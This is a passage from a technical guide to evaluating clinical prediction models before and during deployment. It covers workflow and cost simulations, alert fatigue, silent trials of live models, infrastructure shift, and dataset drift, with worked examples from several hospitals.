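On the Monday schedule, the provider saw about 850 patients with each model. A random selection of that size would have included about 43 who were later readmitted. LACE had a slightly higher AUROC than the regression without laboratory results, but the provider anticipated only 91 readmissions with LACE (95% interval 67 to 101), compared with 155 with the regression (133 to 176). As in the small example, the reason is timing. With the regression, the provider could choose from all the surgical patients still in hospital, but with LACE only from those going home that Monday.

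The regressions' relative advantage over LACE shrank as the provider worked more days a week. The regression with laboratory results anticipated 2.8 times as many readmissions as LACE on the Monday schedule and 1.5 times as many on the five-day schedule. For the regression without laboratory results, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.1. With LACE, about 11% of the patients seen were later readmitted, whatever the schedule, because each extra working day brought a new group of discharges to rank. With the laboratory-based model, this share fell from 30% to 16%, because the provider soon ran out of very high-risk patients and moved further down the list.

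In absolute terms, though, the laboratory-based model anticipated 167 more readmissions than LACE with Monday staffing and 216 more with daily staffing, so a hospital that can afford daily visits still has plenty to gain from the better model.

LACE's disadvantage also depends on the rule that the provider can't help anyone after discharge. *Beyond performance metrics* (Diao, Wedlund and Kvedar, 2021), a commentary on the study, points out that readmission programmes increasingly include steps before, during and after discharge. If the provider could spend Monday phoning patients discharged in the previous week, it could use LACE to rank them all, which would probably close much of the gap with the regression that has a similar AUROC.

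### Costs and the break-even effectiveness

The simulation converts readmissions into money with one formula:

net saving = effectiveness × cost of the readmissions anticipated − cost of staff.

Setting the net saving to zero gives the share of readmissions that visits must prevent for the programme to pay for itself:

break-even effectiveness = cost of staff ÷ cost of the readmissions anticipated.

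On the Monday schedule, staff cost $72,600 whichever model they use. The readmissions that LACE anticipated would have cost $1,320,900, so LACE's break-even effectiveness is 72,600 ÷ 1,320,900, or 5.5%. Those that the laboratory-based model anticipated would have cost $3,745,900, so its break-even effectiveness is 1.9%. The table gives the study's net saving at 10% effectiveness and the break-even effectiveness calculated from the study's costs.

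| Model | Monday only | Monday and Wednesday | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | $301,990 (1.9%) | $469,070 (2.4%) | $523,850 (4.6%) |
| Regression without laboratory results | $150,600 (3.3%) | $233,870 (3.8%) | $272,800 (6.2%) |
| LACE | $59,490 (5.5%) | $112,520 (5.6%) | $208,090 (6.9%) |
| HOSPITAL | $52,640 (5.8%) | $106,130 (5.8%) | $181,330 (7.1%) |

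The 10% is an assumption. Mišić and colleagues consider it conservative because a meta-analysis of readmission programmes found an average reduction of 18%. But those programmes varied in what they did and whom they treated, and nobody had yet tried the planned programme on UCLA's patients. Applying the formula at half and at double the assumed effectiveness gives these net savings:

| Model and schedule | 5% effective | 10% effective | 20% effective |
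|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results, Monday only | $115,000 | $302,000 | $677,000 |
| With laboratory results, Monday and Wednesday | $162,000 | $469,000 | $1,083,000 |
| With laboratory results, Monday to Friday | $35,000 | $524,000 | $1,501,000 |
| LACE, Monday only | −$7,000 | $59,000 | $192,000 |
| LACE, Monday to Friday | −$123,000 | $208,000 | $870,000 |

If visits prevent 5% of readmissions, LACE loses money and the laboratory-based model does best with two days a week. If they prevent 10%, five days is best. The five-day schedule as a whole breaks even at 4.6%, but adding the last three days is worthwhile only if visits prevent at least 8.5% of readmissions, because those days cost $308,550 and cover additional readmissions worth $3.63 million.

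The cost estimates also have weaknesses. When a patient had several diagnosis codes, the study used the one with the most expensive readmissions, which probably overstates savings. Staff costs bias the estimate in the other direction because they include weeks with hardly anyone to visit. The simulated period continues until the last patient's discharge, about four months after admissions in the data end.

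The study also leaves out the cost of putting a model into live use. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one AI model into a workflow. If integrating the laboratory-based model cost $200,000 and integrating LACE cost nothing, the model's saving on the Monday schedule would fall to about $102,000 and its break-even would rise to 7.3%, above LACE's 5.5%. Spreading the cost over more years of use would restore some of the model's advantage.

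### Describing a workflow in APLUS

The UCLA workflow has a single decision, but many pathways have several steps, each with its own delays and limits. Stanford researchers released APLUS, an open-source Python library for simulating such pathways, in 2023. APLUS ML's *Background* describes its main parts:

- A state is a step in care, such as waiting for an appointment, and can last for a set time.
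- A transition moves the patient to another state, either with a given probability or when a condition holds, such as a score above the threshold.
- A utility is a value recorded along the way, in dollars or in years of life adjusted for quality, for example.
- A resource is a capacity that patients share, such as a specialist's appointments. It falls when a patient uses it and refills on a schedule.

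Each patient enters on a particular date and moves through the states until reaching an end state. Time advances in equal steps, which can last anywhere from seconds to days.

APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the library to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that causes no symptoms in about half of patients. The test for it compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. The study used records of 4,452 patients to simulate 500 days at Stanford, averaging 35 patients a day. It compared three models (AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81) in two workflows.

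In the nurse-driven workflow, a central team of nurses reviews the day's scores and picks patients for the ankle test, either those with the highest scores or a random selection of those above a threshold. In the doctor-driven workflow, an alert appears during the patient's visit, and the doctor may or may not read it. Both workflows lead to a specialist with limited appointments. The study measured each model's gain over treating nobody, as a percentage of the gain it would achieve with no limits on staff.

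The tutorial's inputs show where each workflow loses patients. In the doctor-driven version, doctors read 80% of alerts and order the test for 95% of those patients. About 84% of people with the disease have a result low enough for referral, and 80% of those patients complete the follow-up. Multiplying these shares gives the 51% of correctly flagged patients who join the specialist's queue. The specialist sees two patients on each of three days a week, so 12 correctly flagged patients a week are enough to fill all six appointments.

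Suppose the model correctly flags 24 patients a week:

| Share of alerts that doctors read | Patients joining the queue per week | Patients the specialist sees per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 6.1 | 6 |
| 80% | 12.3 | 6 |

The 4% matches the worst case in the tutorial, which cites studies where clinicians overrode up to 96% of alerts. Raising the share from 4% to 40% produces ten times as many specialist visits. Raising it further to 80% adds no more visits, although doctors would treat a few more mild cases themselves. The nurse-driven workflow avoids the problem of unread alerts and lets staff start with the highest scores, but it is still limited to the same six appointments. A hospital in this position would gain more from a second specialist than from a better model or a more prominent alert.

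The utilities need as much scrutiny as the capacities. A healthy person scores 1, and a patient with untreated disease scores 0.85 or 0.60, depending on severity. For most patients, treatment adds only 0.05. But about 16% of people with the disease have test results in a narrow range where prompt medication raises the score from 0.60 to 0.90. Under the study's inputs, these patients account for about half of the possible benefit, so the forecast depends heavily on how well early medication works for them.

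### From simulation to use, 2024 to 2026

Stanford now assesses every AI system proposed for its hospitals, using APLUS to estimate the benefit and weighing it alongside other considerations such as finance and ethics. Callahan and colleagues describe the first six assessments, two of which led to implementation. One of the two was for the artery disease screening model, which they expected to affect about 1,400 patients a year. A model to find heart attacks in the emergency department did not advance because its cost was high for the roughly 150 patients a year it would have affected.

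*Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) reports that the artery disease model went live on 15 May 2025. In the live workflow, which differs from both simulated ones, staff first ask flagged patients about symptoms, through the patient portal or at the start of a visit, and notify the primary care doctor only if the patient has some. This should reduce the specialist's workload, but it will also leave out many of the patients without symptoms, who make up about half of all cases. The earlier simulation counted the benefit of treating those patients, so it must be rerun with the symptom check before its forecast can apply to the live workflow.

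Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) also plan to use APLUS in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*. They will look for patients with this inherited connective tissue disorder, which takes an average of 22.1 years to diagnose. They will vary the specialist clinic's capacity from 10 to 100 new patients a month to find the point at which appointments stop being the main limit. They will run the simulation only if the model's PPV reaches 25% among the highest-scoring fifth of patients. Results are due by the second quarter of 2027.

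The plan for scoring outcomes may count the same benefit twice. The model gains points for each year of delay it avoids when it finds a patient, and loses points for continued delay when it misses one. If finding a patient five years early is worth +5 and missing the same patient is worth −5, finding the patient raises the score by ten points for five years saved, and unnecessary referrals count half as much as they should. Arvan and colleagues intend to report results for a range of weights, which should show how much this matters.

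Such simulations remain rare. Dorosan and colleagues found 886 studies that developed or evaluated decision-support tools, and fewer than 3% of them simulated the surrounding care. Their search ended in May 2023, so it missed newer work such as the NewYork-Presbyterian sepsis simulation described earlier. Of the 21 simulation studies they found, 15 came from the United States alone, and none came from a low- or middle-income country, where staff shortages are often worst.

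### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many false alerts tend to pay less attention to later ones, but few simulations account for this. In the artery disease study, doctors ignore alerts at random, and the share they read stays the same however many alerts the model produces. This makes low thresholds look too good, because the extra alerts catch more true positives without making doctors less likely to read the others.

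The ward from earlier sections shows the size of the error. It had 135 flags in ten days, 40 of them correct, and the top 50 scores included 24 patients who deteriorated. Suppose a looser threshold would give 300 flags, 46 of them correct. The response rates in the fourth column are invented.

| Flags a day | True positives a day | Reached if staff respond to 50% of flags | Response rate with fatigue | Reached with fatigue |
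|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 13.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 15% | 0.7 |

The loosest threshold is best if the response rate is fixed, but worst by a wide margin if alert fatigue lowers that rate. A hospital can estimate how response rates change with alert volume by comparing wards or shifts in its logs, though busy shifts may also have sicker patients. It should also check which alerts staff ignore. If nurses mostly dismiss false alerts, a simulation that drops alerts at random will understate the benefit.

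Fatigue is also a harm in itself. Of the 21 studies that Dorosan and colleagues reviewed, five included an input about staff, such as their capacity or the chance that they follow an alert, but none measured an effect on staff, such as burnout. A forecast can therefore show a saving but omit the strain on the staff expected to deliver it.

### Testing the simulator

The first step is to rule out programming errors. APLUS ML warns of a common one: the user makes a visit conditional on a free nurse but forgets to reduce the number of free nurses after the visit. The nurse then has unlimited time, so changing the capacity has no effect on the results. Testing extreme values exposes mistakes like this. With no nurses, nobody should get a visit, and if visits never work, the programme should lose exactly what its staff cost.

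The team next tests whether the simulator reproduces current practice by running it without the new model and comparing the results with measurements from the hospital, such as waiting times and visits per shift. *Simulation as a tool to model potential workflow enhancements*, a 2023 review of radiotherapy simulations, treats a match on such measures as a reason to trust the simulator's predictions about changes. In *Big data simulations for capacity improvement in a general ophthalmology clinic*, the researchers timed each process and validated the simulation before trying new appointment schedules.

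Suppose nurse visits per shift nearly match, at 7.8 in the simulation and 8.1 on the real ward, but the average wait is 50 minutes in the simulation and 95 on the ward. The simulator is missing something, perhaps the time nurses spend on handovers or walking between wards. The team should add the missing step using measurements from one set of months, then check the waits in different months. Adjusting a number until the average fits could hide the real cause, and the simulator would then give the wrong waits as soon as the workload changed.

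A good match is necessary but doesn't validate the whole forecast. Current practice has no alerts from the new model, so it can't show how staff will respond to them or how much an earlier visit will help. Diao and colleagues note that the entire workflow for the UCLA programme was speculative and could not be validated with data. They call for checks against real-world results and for estimates of uncertainty.

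The remaining uncertainty needs a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the forecast with different inputs. Changing only one input at a time can be misleading. With the laboratory-based model and daily staffing at UCLA, the programme still saves $35,000 if effectiveness is 5% instead of 10%. It still saves $70,000 if staff cost twice as much as expected. But if both happen, it loses $419,000.

It is better to vary the uncertain inputs together and report the range of results. If, for the same programme, any effectiveness from 5% to 20% is equally likely, and so is any staff cost from half to double the original estimate, then 90% of the combinations give a result between a loss of $103,000 and a saving of $1.41 million. The study's 95% interval for this programme, $461,639 to $593,736, is far narrower because it holds effectiveness and staff cost fixed and reflects only chance variation among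 patients. About 9% of all combinations lose money, compared with about 25% with LACE.

Which model saves more is much more certain than how much it saves. Staffing costs the same with either model, and the laboratory-based model anticipates more expensive readmissions, so it beats LACE under every combination of inputs, as long as visits work equally well before and on the day of discharge. To show this, a team should run both models on the same inputs and calculate the difference in savings within each run. Comparing each model's overall range of savings would make the choice look doubtful, because the ranges overlap.

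### Synthetic patient timelines

Most of these simulations reuse real patients' records. A newer option is to generate patients' futures with a model trained on health records, much as a language model continues a text. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from Epic, which was trained on the records of 172 million patients and became available in August 2026. Given a patient's history, the model generates one event at a time, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a discharge. For many of its predictions, the researchers generated 60 possible futures for each patient and estimated the patient's risk as the share of those futures in which the outcome occurred.

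The model predicted 30-day readmission in adults with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.719 for a model trained specifically for that task. Its predictions of length of stay were off by 2.77 days on average. In principle, timelines like these could supply a workflow simulation with arrivals, lengths of stay and readmissions that vary realistically from run to run, including combinations that a small hospital has never recorded.

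Sixty futures give only a coarse estimate of risk. For a patient with a true risk of 5%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so a patient at 5% could easily rank above one at 8% by chance. Generating more futures would reduce the error but take more computing time.

Nagarathnam and colleagues also discarded timelines that did not finish within the length limit. They acknowledge that this is more likely to remove timelines that cover long periods or contain many events. In a simulation of hospital beds, losing long stays would make the wards look emptier than they are. Some of the records also omit deaths outside hospital, so some patients who died appear only to have stopped using the hospital.

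The researchers say their results do not establish that the estimated risks are calibrated for individual patients, and they call for local validation and prospective testing before routine clinical use. They also caution that predicting what followed a change of treatment in past records is different from estimating what the change caused. A generated timeline in which a nurse visits and the patient recovers is therefore not evidence that the visit helped. A team would still need a trial to estimate the visit's effectiveness, an input that strongly affected the UCLA forecast.

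## Running the model silently on live data

In a silent run, the model scores patients on live data, but clinicians don't see the scores. If the laboratory's connection fails at 01:00, the model has to score patients without the results that haven't arrived. A replay of the same night may use them all, because the archive will eventually contain them. A silent run therefore lets the hospital measure how many values are missing in practice, how late the others arrive and how many alerts each shift would receive. It can also reveal that researchers used later events to select a past cohort, as Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) note in *DEPLOYR*.

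### Setting up the run

1. Freeze the model, the flagging threshold and the code that prepares the data, and write down what would count as a pass.
2. Connect the model to the live record and trigger it as in practice, for example every hour or whenever a doctor signs a particular order.
3. Save each score with the time, the patient's identifier and all the inputs as the model received them, including the blanks.
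4. Hide the scores from everyone who treats the patients.
5. Check every day that the expected number of scores has appeared.
6. Stop after the planned number of events, then wait for the last patients' outcomes.
7. Match the outcomes to the saved scores and compare the results with the replay.

Saving the inputs matters because hospitals may later overwrite them. DEPLOYR, the software that Corbin and colleagues built to connect researchers' models to Stanford's health record, stores the inputs with every prediction. A separate program looks up the outcome once it is available.

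Some clinicians can see results without compromising the run if the results are delayed. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) reports that selected clinical leaders at Duke view delayed results to check that the thresholds make sense. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinical team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto chooses a threshold from a table of past results before the run. In a hypothetical example, one threshold gives about 49 alerts a month and a sensitivity of 75%, while a stricter one gives seven alerts and a sensitivity of 19%. After the silent run, the same team decides whether the live results are good enough.

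Yan and colleagues set the length of a run by the outcome rate and the prediction window. A simple calculation starts from the precision the hospital wants. If *s* is the expected sensitivity and *w* is the acceptable margin of error,

events needed = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *w*².

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 62 events. The ward from earlier sections has five deteriorations a day and would reach 62 in 13 days. The precision of a PPV estimate depends on the number of flags instead. Estimating a PPV of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 flags, or 24 days on that ward. A longer run would still be sensible, because 24 days cover only three or four weekends and perhaps no software update.

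The results should include days when the system fails. A patient who deteriorates during an outage would have had no alert in live use and therefore counts as missed.

### Separating infrastructure shift from change over time

Suppose the ward runs its score silently for 20 days, and 100 of 2,000 patients deteriorate. The hospital later extracts data for the same 20 days from its research archive and scores the patients again. The numbers are invented, and the replay results in the first row are scaled to 2,000 patients.

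| Data | Flags | True positives | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of last year's records | 270 | 80 | 80% | 30% |
| Same 20 days, from the archive | 264 | 78 | 78% | 30% |
| Same 20 days, live | 194 | 62 | 62% | 32% |

The score missed 38 patients instead of the expected 20, although the live PPV looks reassuring. The change of period accounts for two percentage points of the fall in sensitivity. The last two rows cover the same patients and differ only in how the data reached the model, so the other 16 points came from the data feed. Late blood results could produce this pattern if the model treats a missing result as normal, because scores would then fall and fewer patients would cross the threshold.

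Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, set out this decomposition formally. For any measure where higher is better, let *P*(past) be performance on the earlier research extract, *P*(live) performance in the silent run, and *P*(re-extracted) performance on the live period's data after a second extraction through the research pipeline. Then

*P*(past) − *P*(live) = [*P*(past) − *P*(re-extracted)] + [*P*(re-extracted) − *P*(live)].

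The first bracket is change over time. The second is infrastructure shift, the difference in performance that occurs because live data arrive differently from the research extract for the same period.

Ötles and colleagues applied this to a model that estimates daily the risk that an adult inpatient will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. The model was a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan from 2013 to 2017. The silent run lasted from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021 and covered 26,864 stays, 188 of them with an infection. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for no infection), so lower is better.

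| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research extract | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research extract | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 overall. Infrastructure shift lowered it by 0.016, while change over time raised it by 0.005. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore have understated the effect of infrastructure shift by about a third. Ötles and colleagues think the pandemic made infections easier to predict, partly by changing which patients were in hospital.

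The Brier score, by contrast, deteriorated mainly because of change over time, which accounts for 0.023 of the deterioration, while infrastructure accounts for 0.003. Infrastructure is the main cause only of the decline in ranking, though the study's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to it. Even before the silent run, the model's highest scores for each stay were far too large to use as probabilities. Predicting a risk of 0.7% for every patient would have given a much better Brier score, about 0.007.

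The AUROC differences are small and uncertain. Even with a year of data, the 95% interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling each dataset separately. For infrastructure shift, resampling the same patients from both extracts would probably have given a narrower interval, because the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9.

### Tracing the faulty inputs

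To find out which inputs were responsible, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the archived values and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the run, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

| Inputs replaced with archived values | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
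| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two extracts at least once. Most of those differences hardly affected the AUROC, so counting mismatches would have been a poor way to judge their effect on performance.

Medications from earlier stays should have been the same in both extracts, but the live system had to build each patient's 90-day history by joining research tables, which could be up to a week behind, to newer live tables. It also identified earlier inpatient stays with a status code that can change over time. The location error was simpler because both systems received the same information from the health record but processed it differently. Running the same code in both would fix it.

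Medications in the current stay were harder because doctors often change or cancel orders after entering them. The team switched to records of drugs that nurses had given. These records arrive later than orders but change less.

Outages caused most of the extreme errors. The live system failed on ten of 356 days. In 46 stays, the patient's highest live score differed from their highest archived score by at least 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days without a live score.

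Most corrections to Michigan's archive arrive within 30 days of discharge, so a team that does its second extraction on the last day of the run will miss some of them and underestimate infrastructure shift.

### How a kidney model fell to an AUROC of 0.50

A much larger failure occurred at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model predicts whether an obstruction will need surgery, which could spare children who don't need surgery some invasive tests. On a random 20% of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

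In a silent run from August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 new kidney scans. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

Kwong and colleagues had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and setting all the ages to zero raised it to 0.57, which was still far too low.

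The main cause was the file format. The original images had been saved as JPEGs, which slightly alters the pixels, and the new ones as PNGs, which does not. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85 with the patient's age and the side of the obstruction included, and to 0.84 with the image alone. Age and side had mattered little. A replay of the original archive could not have revealed the problem, because all its images had been processed the same way.

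The 0.85 is not an independent result, because the team found the fix by experimenting on the same scans. They then retrained the model on both the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.91, or 0.92 with the image alone, which is much better evidence that the fix worked.

The threshold transferred less well. Kwong and colleagues had set it to give 90% sensitivity, but in the second trial it gave 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity, which means about 290 false positives among the 636 unobstructed kidneys.

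### Twelve laboratory models at Stanford

Corbin and colleagues used DEPLOYR to run twelve models silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Each one predicted whether a blood test component, such as sodium or haemoglobin, would be outside the normal range. Signing an order for the test triggered the prediction. They aimed to identify tests with predictable results, which doctors might not need to order.

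All twelve models had a lower AUROC on live data than on past data. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) to 0.08 for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all twelve models suggests a common cause.

The study cannot identify that cause because it reports no second extraction of data from the same five weeks. The past data ended in 2021, so medical practice had at least a year to change. Corbin and colleagues also suspect that some inputs in the research archive were unavailable live and that the two systems' codes did not match perfectly. Consistent with this, the models performed better for patients with more available inputs. The researchers advise basing the final decision to launch on the live figures.

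Computing and storage for the whole run cost less than $300. That excludes the time of the engineers, data scientists and health record specialists who connected the models, which is probably the main expense.

### Pass limits in a cancer centre

A silent run needs limits fixed in advance, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to call almost any result acceptable. George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, set theirs before a 77-day run at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Their model predicts whether a patient in the breast or genitourinary cancer clinics will visit an emergency department within 30 days. To pass:

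- overall AUROC could fall by no more than 0.10 from the original validation
- AUROC for each sex, race, ethnicity and cancer type could also fall by no more than 0.10
- each group's AUROC had to be at least 80% of every other group's

A breach lasting two consecutive weeks would lead to an investigation and possibly retraining.

Overall AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76. For Hispanic and Latino patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.76), a drop right at the limit. George and colleagues conclude that performance remained equivalent across groups, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.10 for Hispanic and Latino patients and 0.03 for other patients.

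The 80% rule also allows large gaps between groups. A group with an AUROC of 0.64 would pass beside a group at 0.80, even though the model's advantage over chance was less than half as large. Weekly figures are also noisy for small groups. If Hispanic and Latino patients had emergency visits at the average rate, they had only about 12 positive observations each week. The standard error of a weekly AUROC would then be about 0.08, so a fall of 0.10 in a single week could easily be chance. Requiring two bad weeks in a row reduces false alarms, but a limit based on the whole run would be more reliable for small groups.

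The run's clearest success was detecting a broken data feed. In the weeks of 16 and 23 May 2022, the number of predictions and the average predicted risk fell sharply, while a measure of change in the inputs rose. The team traced these changes to an outage in the connection to the health record and fixed it. AUROC could not have shown the problem so soon, because it takes 30 days to learn whether a patient has visited an emergency department.

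### Silent runs reported in 2025 and 2026

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model silently on 1,052 heart patients' admissions from January to June 2024 (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). The model used data from the first day of each admission to predict whether the child would stay for one to three days or longer.

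| | Test on past data | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| Short stays correctly predicted | 79% | 70% |
| Long stays correctly predicted | 91% | 82% |

The share of wrong predictions rose from 12% in the earlier test to 22% on live data, although Rigny and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. A change in the mix of patients explains little of the increase. The live figures imply that roughly 37% of stays were short, compared with 27% in the test. If the model's sensitivities had stayed the same, that shift would have reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

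The diagnosis codes are a possible cause. For past patients, the researchers assumed the codes existed before admission and assigned them all to the first day. The assumption is plausible for a specialist hospital that receives children with a known diagnosis. However, the most common codes in the past data included physical therapy and dietary counselling, which staff could have added later in a long stay. If so, the past data gave the model information it would lack on a real first day. Extracting the data again, with each code dated by when it entered the record, could test this.

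Other silent runs take much longer to produce results. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam UMC that runs silently every morning on the day's cardiology outpatients. It predicts unplanned hospitalisation or death within two years, so full results for the first patients take two years. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For the Amsterdam model, this could be admission within 90 days, although a model that predicts early admissions well may be worse at predicting later ones.

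Silent runs vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the model's output against what had happened to patients on site, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist for conducting such trials. An international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing some.

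### What hidden scores cannot reveal

Because nurses never see the alerts, a silent run can't show how they would respond to them. The hospital can still measure how long nurses take to reach patients without alerts, as a baseline for later comparison. It can also ask staff and patients for their views during the run, as Kwong and colleagues did. Of 44 families who answered their questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Such answers help with planning but are weak evidence of what people will do.

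The outcomes may also be misleading if staff already use an older tool. Suppose 50 of the ward's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without any alerts, and the new score flags 135 patients, including 40 of those 50. Nurses responding to the older tool's alerts prevent ten of the 50 deteriorations. If the new score also flagged those ten patients, they count as false positives. Its measured PPV falls from 30% to 22% and its sensitivity from 80% to 75%, although its scores have not changed.

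When staff act on an older tool's alerts while the new score runs silently, comparing the two can be unfair to the older tool. If its alert leads staff to prevent the outcome, the patient is counted as a false alarm for the older tool, but for the new score only if it flagged the patient too. The comparison can also favor the older tool if the definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, because the tool's alerts may prompt those orders and so create cases it appears to have predicted. A hospital replacing the first version of Epic's sepsis model with the second could face both problems. Logging the older tool's alerts and the staff's responses shows how many patients are affected, but not what would have happened to them without the alerts.

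### Withholding an alarm that may be correct

While the scores are hidden, some patients will deteriorate after the model has correctly flagged them. If a nurse's visit prevented a quarter of deteriorations, as in the earlier example, hiding the ward score's 40 correct flags for every 1,000 patients would lead to ten preventable deteriorations. At that rate, extending a run from one month to six would be hard to justify unless the extra data could change the decision to launch.

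Running the model silently makes sense because nobody yet knows whether the flags are correct or the visits work, and patients still receive their usual care. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical duty to test a model in a minimal-risk setting first. Their own results support this. If the first version had gone live, clinicians would have seen all 523 kidneys classified as obstructed, and some children might have had unnecessary tests or even surgery.

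The argument for hiding scores from clinicians is weaker when a researcher can see a high score in real time for a patient whom nobody is treating. The team can hide the scores from researchers too until the patient's outcome is known, or agree in advance on a level of risk at which someone calls the ward. A call may protect the patient, but it also changes care, so the team must log every call and report those patients separately. Because the model is still being tested, a call may also direct staff to the wrong patient.

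An ethics board should settle this before the run begins. In the United States, silent studies typically qualify for faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the board must also decide whether the model is legally a medical device. The hospital can shorten the wait for patients by preparing the alert screen, staff training and comparison group during the silent run.

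## Measuring drift and finding its cause

Between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value (PPV) of a model that predicts hospitalisation or death among US veterans fell by more than a fifth. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but the outcome had become rarer. A hospital that tracked only PPV might have replaced a model that could still rank patients. Hospitals therefore need measurements that can distinguish a failing model from a change in its patients or data, and enough events to distinguish either from chance.

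### Changes in inputs, outcome rates and the relation between them

A model learns from the joint distribution of inputs *x* and outcomes *y*, which describes how often each combination occurs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a difference in this distribution between training and use. Two ways of splitting the distribution show what can change:

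P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

- **Inputs.** P(*x*) changes, but patients with the same data still have the same risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural practices and starts to admit different patients.
- **Outcome rate.** P(*y*) changes, but patients with the disease look the same as before. Influenza becomes rarer in summer, for example, while its symptoms stay the same.
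- **Relation.** P(*y* | *x*) changes, so patients with the same data have a different risk. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, quickly went out of date as surgical results improved, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk of bacterial sepsis to patients with a fever and a 1% risk to everyone else. The hospital flags everyone with a fever. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients in four invented situations.

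| Situation | Patients with fever | Sepsis cases predicted | Actual cases | PPV | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 200 | 48 | 48 | 20% | 17% |
| Inputs: more patients have a fever, with the same risk as before | 400 | 86 | 86 | 20% | 35% |
| Outcome rate: sepsis is half as common, with the same symptoms | 184 | 45 | 24 | 11% | 17% |
| Relation: a virus gives 200 patients without sepsis a fever | 400 | 86 | 48 | 10% | 38% |

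PPV falls by about the same amount when sepsis becomes rarer as when the virus arrives. The false positive rate distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at 17% when only the outcome rate changes. In that case, every patient's odds of sepsis fall by the same factor, so subtracting one constant from the model's log-odds restores calibration. The virus requires a different correction, because it makes a fever weaker evidence of sepsis.

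Before the outcomes are known, the virus and the harmless change in inputs both appear as 400 patients with a fever and 86 predicted cases, so no test that uses only inputs and scores could distinguish them.

### A new records system and a pandemic

In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care records software. The old software stored heart rate under code 211 and the new software stored it under code 220045, so a model that used the old code no longer received a heart rate. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on models that predict death, using 21,877 intensive care stays. With the raw codes as inputs, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.29. It fell by only 0.06 when the 181 raw measurements were grouped into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same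 input.

Most of the models that used raw codes recovered slowly, even with yearly retraining on all earlier records. One type of neural network began to improve only after about two years of new data.

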